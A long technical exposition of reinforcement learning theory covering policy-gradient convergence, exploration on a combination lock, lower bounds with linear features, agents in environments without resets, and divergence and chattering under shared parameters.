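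While the agent is learning the right action two places further down, the probability of moving down keeps shrinking. If that learning takes T updates, the probability falls to order 1/T. Later the gamble replaces quitting as the favourite action, which lowers the probability of moving down to about 1/T^1.5. Recovery time is proportional to the inverse of this probability, so it is about T^1.5 updates. Leaving out constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places further up take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

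The convergence theorem holds in these problems too, but with an astronomically large constant. Value iteration solves the same problems easily, getting every state value to within 0.07 in at most 265 sweeps when γ = 0.99. The problems are also artificial and very large. Li and colleagues tuned the rewards to make convergence slow, and their proof requires a number of states that grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which for γ = 0.99 is a trillion times an unspecified constant. The result rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but it doesn't show how often convergence is this slow in ordinary problems.

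### Two remedies

One remedy, *entropy regularisation*, keeps action probabilities from getting too small by adding a bonus to the reward. The bonus is a weight τ times the policy's entropy, −Σ π log π, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Mei and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, again provided every state has a positive starting probability. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends this kind of result beyond tables.

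But the agent now converges to the best policy for the modified reward. In the three-action example with τ = 0.1, that policy takes the best action 73% of the time and the second-best 27%, which lowers the expected reward by 0.027. Cen and Chi (2023) show in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* that, in general, this loss is at most τ · log|A| / (1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. A smaller τ reduces the loss but also weakens the protection. For a single state, one of Mei and colleagues' bounds on the number of updates grows as e^(1/τ).

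Agarwal and colleagues use a harsher penalty, which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The number of updates needed is then at most polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the effective horizon, as long as the starting distribution covers the states that an optimal policy visits.

The other remedy changes the direction of the step. *Natural policy gradient* corrects the gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a softmax table the correction cancels both d(s) and π(a | s), and the update becomes

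θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

A rare action with a large advantage now rises as fast as a common one. In the three-action example, with the same bad start and step size of 0.4, the best action overtakes the second-best after 41 updates and reaches a probability of 99% after 156. Agarwal and colleagues proved that 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates are enough for an error of ε, however many states and actions there are, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the step size is suitable. For the problems of Li and colleagues with γ = 0.99, this is fewer than 600,000 updates.

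### What sampling changes

These theorems all assume exact gradients. Computing those generally requires knowing the transition probabilities and rewards, and anyone who knows them could run value iteration instead. A learning agent has to estimate the gradient from the actions it takes. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that estimating the gradient this way reverses the ranking of the methods. They studied a single state with positive, noiseless rewards, where the agent sees only the reward of the action it chose.

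The agent sees only the reward of the action it chooses, so it compensates by dividing that reward by the action's probability. In the natural version, each choice of an action then raises that action's parameter by η · r / π(a), even if the action is a poor one, which makes the agent more likely to choose it again. If the three actions start out equally likely and η is 0.4, the chance that the agent picks the second-best action first and never picks anything else is about 8%. The 2021 paper proves that the agent has some chance of settling permanently on any action, including the worst.

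Plain policy gradient is safer because its update for the chosen action contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as that action becomes more likely. Even if the agent picks the same bad action t times in a row, the other actions together keep a probability of order 1/t. This probability falls slowly enough that the agent is certain to try another action eventually, as with the fading exploration that SARSA needs.

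Mei and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, a method that treats good and bad actions alike when it samples only one of them can be certain to converge to the best action or have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both. Knowing something about the rewards in advance removes this trade-off. If the agent subtracts 0.95 from every reward in the example, only the best action becomes more likely when sampled, and the natural method succeeds every time. But choosing 0.95 requires knowing that it lies between the top two rewards.

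They suggest that this explains why practical relatives of natural policy gradient, such as the PPO algorithm, give such different results from one random seed to the next. The explanation is plausible but goes beyond the theorems, which don't cover noisy rewards or PPO's extra safeguards. A practical response would be to run the algorithm several times and keep the best result. If one run fails a fifth of the time, five independent runs all fail about three times in 10,000.

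Until recently, convergence proofs for the plain method with sampled gradients required step sizes that shrank over time or were small enough for the problem, and the right size depended on quantities the agent doesn't know. *Small steps no more* (2025) removes this requirement for problems with a single state and bounded, noisy rewards, where no two actions have the same average reward. It proves that with any constant step size, the probability of choosing the best action converges to 1 almost surely.

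The first half of the proof shows that the agent can't settle on one action and try the others only finitely often. If it did, the probabilities of those other actions, summed over all steps, would be finite. Only finitely many updates would come from trying the other actions, and the rest would be proportional to these probabilities, so all parameters would stay bounded. But then every action's probability would stay above some fixed positive level, and the agent would keep trying them all forever, which contradicts the assumption.

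The theorem gives no useful time limit for large steps. Suppose η is 100 in the three-action example and the agent happens to pick the second-best action first. That one update puts that action's parameter 90 above the other two and leaves the other actions with a combined probability below 10⁻³⁸. The agent will still find the best action eventually, but not within any practical amount of time.

*Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves a similar result for actions described by features instead of separate parameters, provided the features meet certain conditions. It also shows that the average loss over T steps eventually falls about as fast as ln(T)/T. Both 2025 results concern a single state, where the value of an action doesn't depend on what the agent has yet to learn in other states, so they don't address the delay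 that builds up along Li and colleagues' chain.

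## The combination lock and the cost of trying everything

Trying every action in every state, as the convergence theorems require, can take an enormous number of attempts even in a problem as small as a combination lock. The lock has 20 steps, and at each step the agent presses one of two buttons, left or right. One sequence of 20 presses opens it and earns a reward of 1. Any wrong press jams the lock, and the agent earns nothing until the episode ends and the lock resets. The agent can see which step it has reached and whether the lock has jammed, so there are only 21 states.

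An agent that presses buttons at random has one chance in 2²⁰ of opening the lock in each episode, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to open it once. The first success raises only the table entry for the last press, because Q-learning carries a reward back one step at a time. An agent that acts greedily and breaks ties at random then has to guess the first 19 presses again, then the first 18, and so on, so learning the full combination takes about 2.1 million episodes on average.

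The search takes even longer if the agent breaks ties in a fixed way. Suppose it presses left whenever the two entries are equal, and makes 10% of its presses at random. Until the first success every entry is zero, so it presses right only 5% of the time. If the sequence contains ten lefts and ten rights, the first success takes about 17 trillion episodes on average.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which allow unlimited time. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) says this kind of exploration may take time exponential in the number of states. With a single state, random exploration is tolerable because its total loss over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), compared with √T for the best methods. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls random exploration on the lock "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal".

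Now suppose the agent keeps a record of what it has tried. In each episode it repeats the presses that worked, then presses a button it has not yet tried at the next step. There are 40 combinations of step and button, and every episode tests at least one new one, so the agent needs at most 40 episodes. In fact it never needs more than 21, because it can fail at most once at each step, and the average is 11. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) makes the same comparison with a diver looking for a chest on the sea floor, who needs 2^N episodes when acting at random and at most N with a method that tracks what is still unknown.

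The record helps only because the agent can recognise where it is. Imagine a version in which every sequence of presses leads to a different state, so that the states form a binary tree with 1,048,576 final branches, one of which gives the reward. A wrong press no longer visibly jams the lock, but leads to new states where the reward might still be. The agent can do no better than avoid repeating a sequence, and it then needs about 524,000 episodes on average, half as many as an agent that guesses at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that this is the worst case for deterministic problems. With A actions and T steps, about A^T/2 episodes always give an even chance of finding an optimal policy, and some problem requires that many.

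The lock and the tree have the same number of steps, the same buttons and the same single winning sequence, but the lock has 21 states and the tree has more than a million.

### Optimism under uncertainty

The record-keeping agent follows a principle called *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means assuming that an uncertain action is as good as the data allow. R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, applies this principle by treating every action it has not tried enough times as if it led to the highest possible reward. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, R-max needs at most S · A · T steps, or S · A episodes, for deterministic problems with S states. This upper bound is 42 episodes for the lock, counting the two buttons in the jammed state, and over two million for the tree.

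When rewards are noisy, one try is not enough to judge an action, so the optimism has to fade gradually. Chen and colleagues explain this in a problem with a single state, using the *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. It scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 log(T²/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, T is the number of rounds and δ is a small probability of error. With high probability, the score is at least as high as the action's true average. The agent takes the action with the highest score, and either that action is good or the agent gathers data that lower its score. So if an action's true average is Δ below the best, the agent tries it a number of times proportional to 1/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor.

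UCB-VI extends the idea to many states. After each episode of H steps, it estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and then computes optimistic Q-values backwards from the last step:

Q_h(s, a) = min{ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s, a), H }

P̂ is the estimated probability, V_{h+1} is the highest optimistic Q-value at the next step, and the bonus b is about H/√n in the simplest version. The cap is H because rewards are at most 1 per step. Because the calculation runs backwards, a large bonus for an untried button at step 20 raises the value of the earlier presses that lead there. The agent will then make 19 correct presses in a row to test one button, which random exploration almost never does.

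Researchers usually measure such algorithms by *regret*, the total reward lost over all episodes compared with an optimal policy. When the rules may differ from one step of an episode to the next, every algorithm has a regret of at least about √(H²SAT) on some problem, where T is now the total number of steps. Once T is large, UCB-VI matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. When regret grows as √T, the average loss per step tends to zero.

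Q-learning can use the same principle without estimating any probabilities, by adding a bonus to each target. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) proved a regret bound of about √(H³SAT) for this approach. They believed it was the first √T guarantee for a method that neither builds a model nor relies on a simulator. *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient? An Extended Analysis* (2020) reports that the regret bound is H times the lower bound with a simple bonus and √H times the lower bound with a bonus based on the observed variance. For a 20-step problem, these factors are 20 and about 4.5. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which introduced UCB-VI, observes that almost all methods with polynomial guarantees use optimism.

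These bounds are much looser than the count of 40 episodes. Chen and colleagues point out that the guarantee for UCB-VI becomes optimal only after about S³AH³ episodes. For the 20-step lock this is 148 million, far more than random guessing needs. For a 50-step lock it is about 33 billion, while random guessing needs 1.1 quadrillion. UCB-VI may well open the short lock sooner than its proof guarantees, and later model-based methods have guarantees without the long initial wait. Chen and colleagues also find that, after that wait, learning a good policy through optimistic exploration takes about as many samples as learning it from a simulator that can start in any state, so exploration need not be a serious obstacle in a table of moderate size.

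### Do good features remove the dependence on states?

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, and a table for the tree, or for most problems that engineers care about, is too large to fill. A learner might avoid this if it had a short description of each state and action, a list of d numbers φ(s, a) called *features*, such that

Q*(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

for some unknown weights θ. This says that Q* is exactly linear in the features. There are then only d unknown numbers, however many states there are, and ordinary linear regression could find them from about d noiseless values of Q*.

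Such features don't always exist. For the tree, a feature map that works whichever branch holds the reward needs a separate dimension for each of the million final branches, so it is no shorter than the table. For years it was an open question whether an agent could learn efficiently when a problem did have a short list of perfect features and the agent knew them.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that when the optimal action-value function is linear in d known features, the number of samples needed can still grow exponentially in d or in the number of steps H, whichever gives the smaller number. This holds even if a simulator lets the learner test any action in any state.

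Learning is difficult here because the learner observes rewards, not values of Q*. Except at the last step, Q* includes what an optimal policy would earn afterwards, and the learner doesn't yet have such a policy. At the last step Q* is just the expected reward, so regression could start there and work backwards. Weisz and colleagues designed their problems to make this fail. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Each action's features point in one of these directions, and the weights θ point in one of them too, so one action stands out and the others look almost alike. At the last step even the best action is better only by an exponentially small amount, too small to detect through the randomness in the rewards. The difference grows towards the first step, where it matters but the learner can't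 measure it.

Requiring the best action to be clearly better than the second-best in every state restores efficient learning when the learner has a simulator. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, showed that this requirement doesn't help an agent that has to reach each state by acting. In their problems, each move ends the useful part of the episode with probability at least one half. The agent learns about the best action only if it happens to take it or survives to the last step. With 20 steps, it survives in at most one episode in 524,288. A simulator removes this obstacle because it can place the learner directly at the last step.

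The best action is hard to find by chance because there are exponentially many actions, as in Weisz and colleagues' problems. The number of actions grows slowly with the number of features, though. Wang and colleagues' construction needs about 4,000 features to reach a million actions.

With few actions, the number of samples can be manageable, but the computation takes too long. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) studies problems with three actions and deterministic moves in which both Q* and the optimal state values are linear. Known algorithms need only polynomially many samples for these problems. A 2022 proof had shown that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time, even with two actions, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Under a stronger assumption about how hard logic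 puzzles are, Kane and colleagues showed that the running time must be exponential in roughly the fourth root of the smaller of d and H.

Their proof encodes such a puzzle, known as 3-SAT, in the learning problem. Each state is an assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and actions change the variables. Rewards favour reaching a satisfying assignment quickly, but they are random and almost always zero, so the agent learns little from them. An agent that earned a high return would have solved the puzzle. If the rewards were deterministic, an algorithm could find the policy in time proportional to dH.

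What restores efficient learning is structure in the environment itself. In a *linear MDP*, the expected reward is linear in the features, and so is the probability of moving to each next state:

R(s, a) = Σ_i w_i φ_i(s, a),  P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i m_i(s′) φ_i(s, a)

The Bellman target is then also linear in the features for any guess V at the next states' values, with weights w_i + Σ_s′ m_i(s′)V(s′). The learner can work backwards by regression, because its targets are always linear, even while its value estimates are wrong. Linearity of Q* alone guarantees linear targets only when the values are correct.

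*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) compares the cases. Without logarithms and the dependence on the number of steps per episode, the best achievable regret over T rounds is as follows.

| What the learner can rely on | Regret |
|---|---|
| A table with S states and A actions | √(SAT) |
| Linear MDP with d features | d√T |
| Only Q* is linear | 2^d |
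| Only Q* is linear, but nothing is random | d |

Other conditions also suffice, such as having a simulator and features in which the values of every policy are linear. If the features miss the true values by up to ε, an efficient method can still guarantee a policy within about √d · ε of the best, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is about 100ε. Weisz and colleagues report that requiring an error of order ε makes the number of simulator queries exponential again.

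### Why benchmarks are easier than the worst case

Engineers have trained agents on games with millions of states while the agents explored mostly at random. Laidlaw and colleagues asked what makes this possible. They took 155 deterministic problems from three common benchmarks (67 from Atari games, 55 from the Procgen game suite and 33 grid worlds) and computed the complete table of states, moves and rewards for each. Then they ran two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps on every problem. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 problems and DQN in 117, while neither algorithm found one in 36 problems.

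In 104 of the 155 problems, an agent can act optimally by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest Q-value under a policy that acts completely at random. PPO succeeded in 80 of those 104 problems, but in only 15 of the other 51.

To turn this into a measure of difficulty, Laidlaw and colleagues analysed a simple algorithm. At each step in turn, it tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m episodes of random play, and fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. This takes T²A^k m steps, or T²A^H where H = k + log_A m. Their *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives the algorithm an even chance of success. Chen and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated quantity, 1/(1 − γ).

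The number of random episodes matters as much as the depth of the search. On the combination lock, the correct first press has a value of 1/2¹⁹ under random play and the wrong one has a value of zero, so the ranking is right from the start. But the agent needs around half a million random episodes to see the difference, and the effective horizon is about 20, no better than the full length of the lock. If every correct press earned a reward of 1, a handful of episodes would be enough. That would still be true if the lock gave all these rewards at the end, because random play would still show which first press led to more reward.

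The first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with three actions, are closer to this easy case. The worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps, but the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the bound to about 180 million. PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Across the problems that PPO solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.26 for the S · A · T bound for optimistic exploration. For DQN, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.31. The effective-horizon bound was typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. In 86% of cases it also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed, compared with 75% for the best earlier bound. For DQN, its predictions were correct in 86% of cases, compared with 85% for two earlier bounds.

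When the rewards were changed to give more frequent feedback, the predicted change in difficulty correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure did better for DQN, at 0.70.

The study makes a good case that exponential lower bounds are a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks, but an engineer can't use it to predict whether a new problem will be easy. Computing the effective horizon requires the full table, and anyone who has that can calculate an optimal policy directly. The theory covers only deterministic problems with a finite set of actions, and it leaves out generalisation, the use of experience from one state in similar ones. Games may also be easier than other problems, since designers usually want beginners to score occasionally.

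The effective horizon also depends on the policy the agent explores with, which doesn't have to be random. An agent that starts out pressing the correct button 90% of the time at each step opens the 20-step lock about once in eight episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their measure predicted how much a pre-trained starting policy helped in 82 of their problems. The same issue arises when a language model almost never produces an answer that earns a reward.

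### Mistakes without a reset

So far, every failed attempt has used up one episode. Suppose instead that the lock never resets, so the first wrong press jams it for good. Keeping a record is now useless, and any agent has a one in 1,048,576 chance of opening the lock. The theorems exclude such problems by assuming that the agent can always get back to every state, an assumption known as *ergodicity*.

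*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without it. The paper considers agents that might face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time or never return to an earlier state. Such an agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in each of these environments, the gap between its policy's value and the best achievable value tends to zero with probability one.

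Asymptotic optimality is defined by the best value achievable from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has permanently jammed the lock counts as optimal, because no policy could earn more from there. The definition therefore does not require an agent to avoid traps.

It also forces the agent to keep taking risks. Suppose the agent permanently stops trying a certain course of action in a certain kind of situation. There is another possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, but in which that course of action would now lead to the highest reward forever. The agent would behave the same way there and miss the reward, so it would not be optimal in every environment. To keep its guarantee, it has to try everything infinitely often. The exception is an environment where the agent can already get nearly the maximum reward forever, which leaves nothing better to look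 for. Cohen and colleagues rule this out with their No Heaven assumption.

If the agent keeps getting chances to cause an event, such as its own destruction, and each attempt has at least a 1% chance of succeeding, the probability that the event has happened is at least 63% after 100 attempts and at least 99.3% after 500. By the theorem, with probability one, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops having recognisable opportunities to cause it. The agent therefore either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself.

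Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, which is their interpretation and not part of the theorem. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose this ability only by losing much of its power to act, but concede that the word would not suit a chess program. A well-designed enclosure might also remove the means of self-destruction and still let the agent do useful work, though it would limit what the agent could explore.

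Ordinary trained agents don't have this guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will destroy themselves. Even an agent whose exploration rate falls as 1/t can miss features of an environment that appear less and less often. Most practical agents stop exploring much sooner. The actions they never tried come up again in the dispute over whether trained agents seek reward.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows the dangers. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and the existing asymptotically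 optimal agents. But the proof guarantees only that the agent will at least match the mentor, and its safety while it learns depends on the mentor avoiding the traps.

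## A two-state problem where shared parameters break the guarantee

The convergence proof for Q-learning requires a table with a separate value for each action in each state, which is impractical for large problems. When states share parameters instead, the estimates can grow without limit.

Two states and a single parameter w are enough to show this. The estimated values of the first and second states are w and 2w. In each state, the agent has only one action, which moves it to the other state, and it never earns any reward. The true values are therefore both zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly.

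Let γ be 0.99 and the step size 0.1, and suppose the learner updates only the first state. The target for that state is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w and the current estimate is w, so the update adds 0.1 × 0.98w to w. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, and 100 updates multiply it by about 11,500. The error grows because each update moves the target almost twice as far as it moves the estimate.

An update in the second state shrinks w instead. The target there is 0.99w and the estimate is 2w. With linear features, the learner multiplies each correction by the state's feature, here 2, so w changes by 0.1 × 2 × (−1.01w), which multiplies it by 0.798. If the learner alternates between the two states, as an agent walking back and forth would, 100 updates reduce w to less than a seven-hundredth of its starting value. On average, w grows only if fewer than about a third of the updates happen in the second state.

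### Why on-policy data prevents divergence

Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that this works for any linear features, as long as the learner evaluates one fixed policy and updates states as often as that policy visits them. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2026), a corrected version of a 2008 conference paper, gives a short form of the argument.

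Rewards don't affect whether the parameters diverge, so we can leave them out. Let v(s) be the estimate for state s, and s′ the next state. On average, an update pushes the parameters away from zero in proportion to γ times the average of v(s)·v(s′), and pulls them back in proportion to the average of v(s)². In the long run, an agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, so v(s′)² has the same average as v(s)². The average of v(s)·v(s′) therefore can't exceed the average of v(s)², so the push is at most γ times the pull.

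In the example, the average product is 2w² and the average square is 2.5w², so the push is 1.98w² and the pull is 2.5w². When the learner updates only the first state, the push is still 1.98w² but the pull drops to w².

Estimates can converge and still be inaccurate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also proved that the error in the limit, averaged over the states the agent visits, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow. For γ = 0.99, that factor is 100.

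### Baird's counterexample and the deadly triad

The two-state problem has only one parameter, but the guarantee can also fail when there are more parameters than states. Leemon Baird published a counterexample in 1995 whose best-known version has seven states and eight parameters, with features that can represent any set of values. The estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each upper state i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh state. All rewards are zero. The learner evaluates the policy that always moves to the seventh state, but it updates all seven states equally often.

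Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other parameters at 1, with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. The estimate is then 3 for each upper state and 12 for the seventh state. An update in an upper state has a target of 0.99 × 12 = 11.88 and raises w₈ by about 0.09, which raises the seventh state's estimate by about 0.18. An update in the seventh state lowers that estimate by only 0.006, because its target is 99% of the estimate itself. Six out of seven updates happen in upper states, so the estimates grow without limit, even if the learner averages out all the randomness. If the agent followed the policy that the learner is evaluating, it would stay in the seventh state, and the estimate there would slowly shrink to zero.

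Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the *deadly triad*. In the two-state example, removing any one of them stops the growth. If each state had its own parameter, updating the first state's value would not change the second's. If the learner used the actual return, which is zero, as its target, each update would shrink w by 10%. On-policy data would balance the updates in the two states.

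Q-learning with features has all three ingredients, since it learns about the greedy policy from data that include exploratory actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, finds the same three in a method economists use to infer people's preferences from records of their choices.

### Three runs from one starting point

Divergence is easier to notice than failures in which the parameters stay bounded. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) studied these bounded failures in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*. Their first problem has two states, two actions, x and y, and γ = 0.9. The four Q-values depend on two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. The features are perfect in the sense that the estimates equal Q* exactly when θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.

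The experiment used a variant of DQN with linear features instead of the usual neural network. DQN is a form of Q-learning that reuses stored experiences and computes its targets from an older copy of its parameters. All three runs started from the same parameters, at which the greedy policy was already optimal, and the agent explored 5% of the time. One run converged to the optimal policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third kept switching between two suboptimal policies.

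From the transition probabilities and rewards in the paper, we can compute what each policy is worth, and where the average update leads while the agent follows it:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Average update leads towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | x | 2.58 | 1.91 | the same policy |
| y | y | 0.39 | −0.55 | the same policy |
| x | x | −1.34 | −1.52 | x in state 1, y in state 2 |
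| x | y | −2.38 | −2.76 | x in both states |

To explain the runs, Gopalan and Thoppe analysed a simpler algorithm without the stored experiences or the older copy. It draws each state at random, with probability equal to how often the agent's current policy visits that state in the long run. They divided the plane of possible parameters into *greedy regions*, within which the greedy policy is the same. In this problem the borders are the lines θ₂ = 0.86θ₁, where the actions tie in state 1, and θ₂ = −0.19θ₁, where they tie in state 2.

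Inside a region, the agent's policy doesn't change, so neither does its mix of data. The average update is then a linear function of the parameters and leads towards a single point, which Gopalan and Thoppe call the region's landmark. If the landmark lies inside its own region, the parameters can settle there. This is true of the optimal policy's landmark, (1, 0), but also of the landmark for taking y in both states, at about (0.23, −0.59), so the learner can get stuck at the second point.

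The agent can get stuck even though the features can represent Q* exactly. While it follows a worse policy, it is fitting that policy's values, which the features may not be able to represent. It has only two parameters to fit four values, so its estimates are a compromise. At the landmark for y in both states, the estimates in state 2 are −0.56 for x and 0.46 for y. The true values under that policy are −0.11 and −0.55, so x is actually better. But under that policy the agent takes x in state 2 in only 1.7% of steps, so an error there carries little weight and the estimates still favor y.

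### The jump at the border

At a border, two actions have equal estimated values, so a tiny change in the parameters can switch which one is greedy. The agent then takes the new greedy action 97.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. This switch abruptly changes the mix of data and the direction of the average update. The target doesn't jump, because the two estimates are equal at the border.

Standard convergence proofs approximate the learner's path by a differential equation, and such jumps can leave that equation without a solution. For example, a parameter that moves down one step when it is positive and up one step otherwise converges to zero with shrinking steps, even though the update at zero is not zero. Gopalan and Thoppe therefore use a *differential inclusion*, which allows more than one direction at a single point. On a border it allows any mixture of the directions on the two sides,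 so the parameters can come to rest where some mixture is zero.

The agent switches between the two worst policies in the table because each policy's landmark lies in the other's region. The updates therefore push the parameters to the border from both sides, and the parameters then slide along the border to a point where the two pushes cancel. At that point the agent follows the worst policy about 90% of the time, a figure calculated from the paper's numbers for the simpler algorithm.

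Gopalan and Thoppe prove that if the parameters stay bounded and the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration hold, the learner can end up only in sets that the differential inclusion permits. In this problem they find four such points: the two landmarks above, the resting point on the border, and an unstable point that random noise drives the parameters away from. They don't formally prove that the list is complete.

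Luck plays no part in the second problem, which also has two states and two actions. The parameters can settle at only one point, and that point belongs to the worst of the four policies. That policy is worth −4.36 from the first state and −1.86 from the second, while the best is worth −0.34 and 0.72. Some parameter settings, such as (−0.1, −1), make the best policy the greedy one, but the updates move the parameters away from them.

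### Why a table has no such traps

Q-learning with a table shifts its mix of data just as abruptly when the greedy action changes. But each table entry moves towards its own Bellman target, so the mix affects how often the entry moves but not in which direction. When states share parameters, errors from different states update the same few parameters, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, so a new mix of data can reverse the direction of the update.

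In the tabular case, Gopalan and Thoppe prove that the largest error in the table keeps falling whatever the greedy policy is, at a rate of at least p(1 − γ), where p is the smallest share of time the agent ever spends on any state-action pair. A quantity that falls everywhere except at the goal is called a *Lyapunov function*. If one exists for the whole parameter space, the learner can settle only at the goal. In *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, Chen and Maguluri (2026) derive finite-time guarantees for Q-learning from a smoothed version of the largest error. Gopalan and Thoppe's first problem with shared parameters cannot have a Lyapunov function for the whole parameter space, because the learner can come to rest at more than one point.

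### Chattering

SARSA learns about the policy it follows, so by the argument of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy its parameters don't grow without limit. But it may never settle on one policy. In 1996, Geoffrey Gordon described a problem in which SARSA switches between policies endlessly while its parameters stay bounded. Researchers call this switching *chattering*.

In Gordon's problem, the agent chooses between an upper path that pays 2 at the end and a lower path that pays 1. Each path has its own intermediate state, but the two states share one parameter, M. The Q-values of both choices move towards M, and M moves towards the agent's recent rewards. If the agent mostly takes the lower path, M falls, and the lower path's Q-value falls faster than the upper path's because the agent updates it more often. The upper path then has the higher Q-value, so the agent switches to it and M rises. But M and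 the two Q-values end up nearly equal, so a few exploratory trips along the lower path are enough to reverse the ranking again.

Researchers disagree about whether shrinking step sizes help. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2023) reports that the parameters keep oscillating even when the step sizes shrink. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that in Gordon's problem all three parameters settle at the same value, somewhere between 1 + ε and 2 − ε, where ε is the probability of taking the lower-ranked path, though the policy might keep switching. If they are right, that value is also the agent's average reward, because M has to match the average reward. With ε = 0.1, the agent could end up averaging anything from 1.1 to 1.9, depending on chance.

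In a 1999 list of open questions, Richard Sutton suggested that chattering might be perfectly satisfactory in practice, since the parameters seemed to stay near those of a good policy. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that this isn't always so, using examples small enough to check by hand.

The agent starts in state A and goes left or right. The left path leads through B and then D, and earns 0 in total. The right path leads through C and then E, and earns 2. B shares its estimate with E, and C shares its estimate with D. The learner evaluates its current policy perfectly in the states that policy visits, then switches to whichever direction now looks better, and repeats. The three versions differ only in the order in which the rewards arrive along each path:

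| Version | Estimates after going left | Estimates after going right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | B 0, C 1: switch to right | B 3, C 2: switch to left | Alternates forever |
| Two fixed points | B 0, C −1: stay left | B −1, C 2: stay right | Keeps its first choice |
| Worst case | B 0, C −1: stay left | B 3, C 2: switch to left | Always ends up going left |

In the worst case, the right path gives a reward of −1 after C and 3 after E. An agent that goes right correctly learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. Because B shares its estimate with E, B now also appears to be worth 3, so the agent goes left. There it learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth −1. This makes C appear to be worth −1, so the agent never goes right again.

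This learner is on-policy and doesn't bootstrap, so it lacks two of the three ingredients of the deadly triad. The problem arises because it chooses between actions using estimates for states that the current policy never visits. Young and Sutton found the same behaviour in a range of algorithms, including some with neural networks. They suggest that evaluating all policies on one fixed mix of states might help, but the agent could then no longer concentrate on the states that matter to its improving policy.

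### When no policy is best from every state

With shared parameters, an optimal policy may not even be well defined. Blackwell's theorem guarantees a policy that is best from every state only if the agent can choose its action in each state independently. Abhishek Naik and colleagues argued in 2019 that tasks that go on forever therefore have no well-defined optimal policy when discounting is combined with function approximation.

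Suppose the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and its features are the same in both. Action x gives a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and action y does the reverse. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always choosing x has a value of 5.26 from the first state and 4.74 from the second. Always choosing y swaps these values. Choosing between x and y at random gives values between these two, so no available policy is best from both states.

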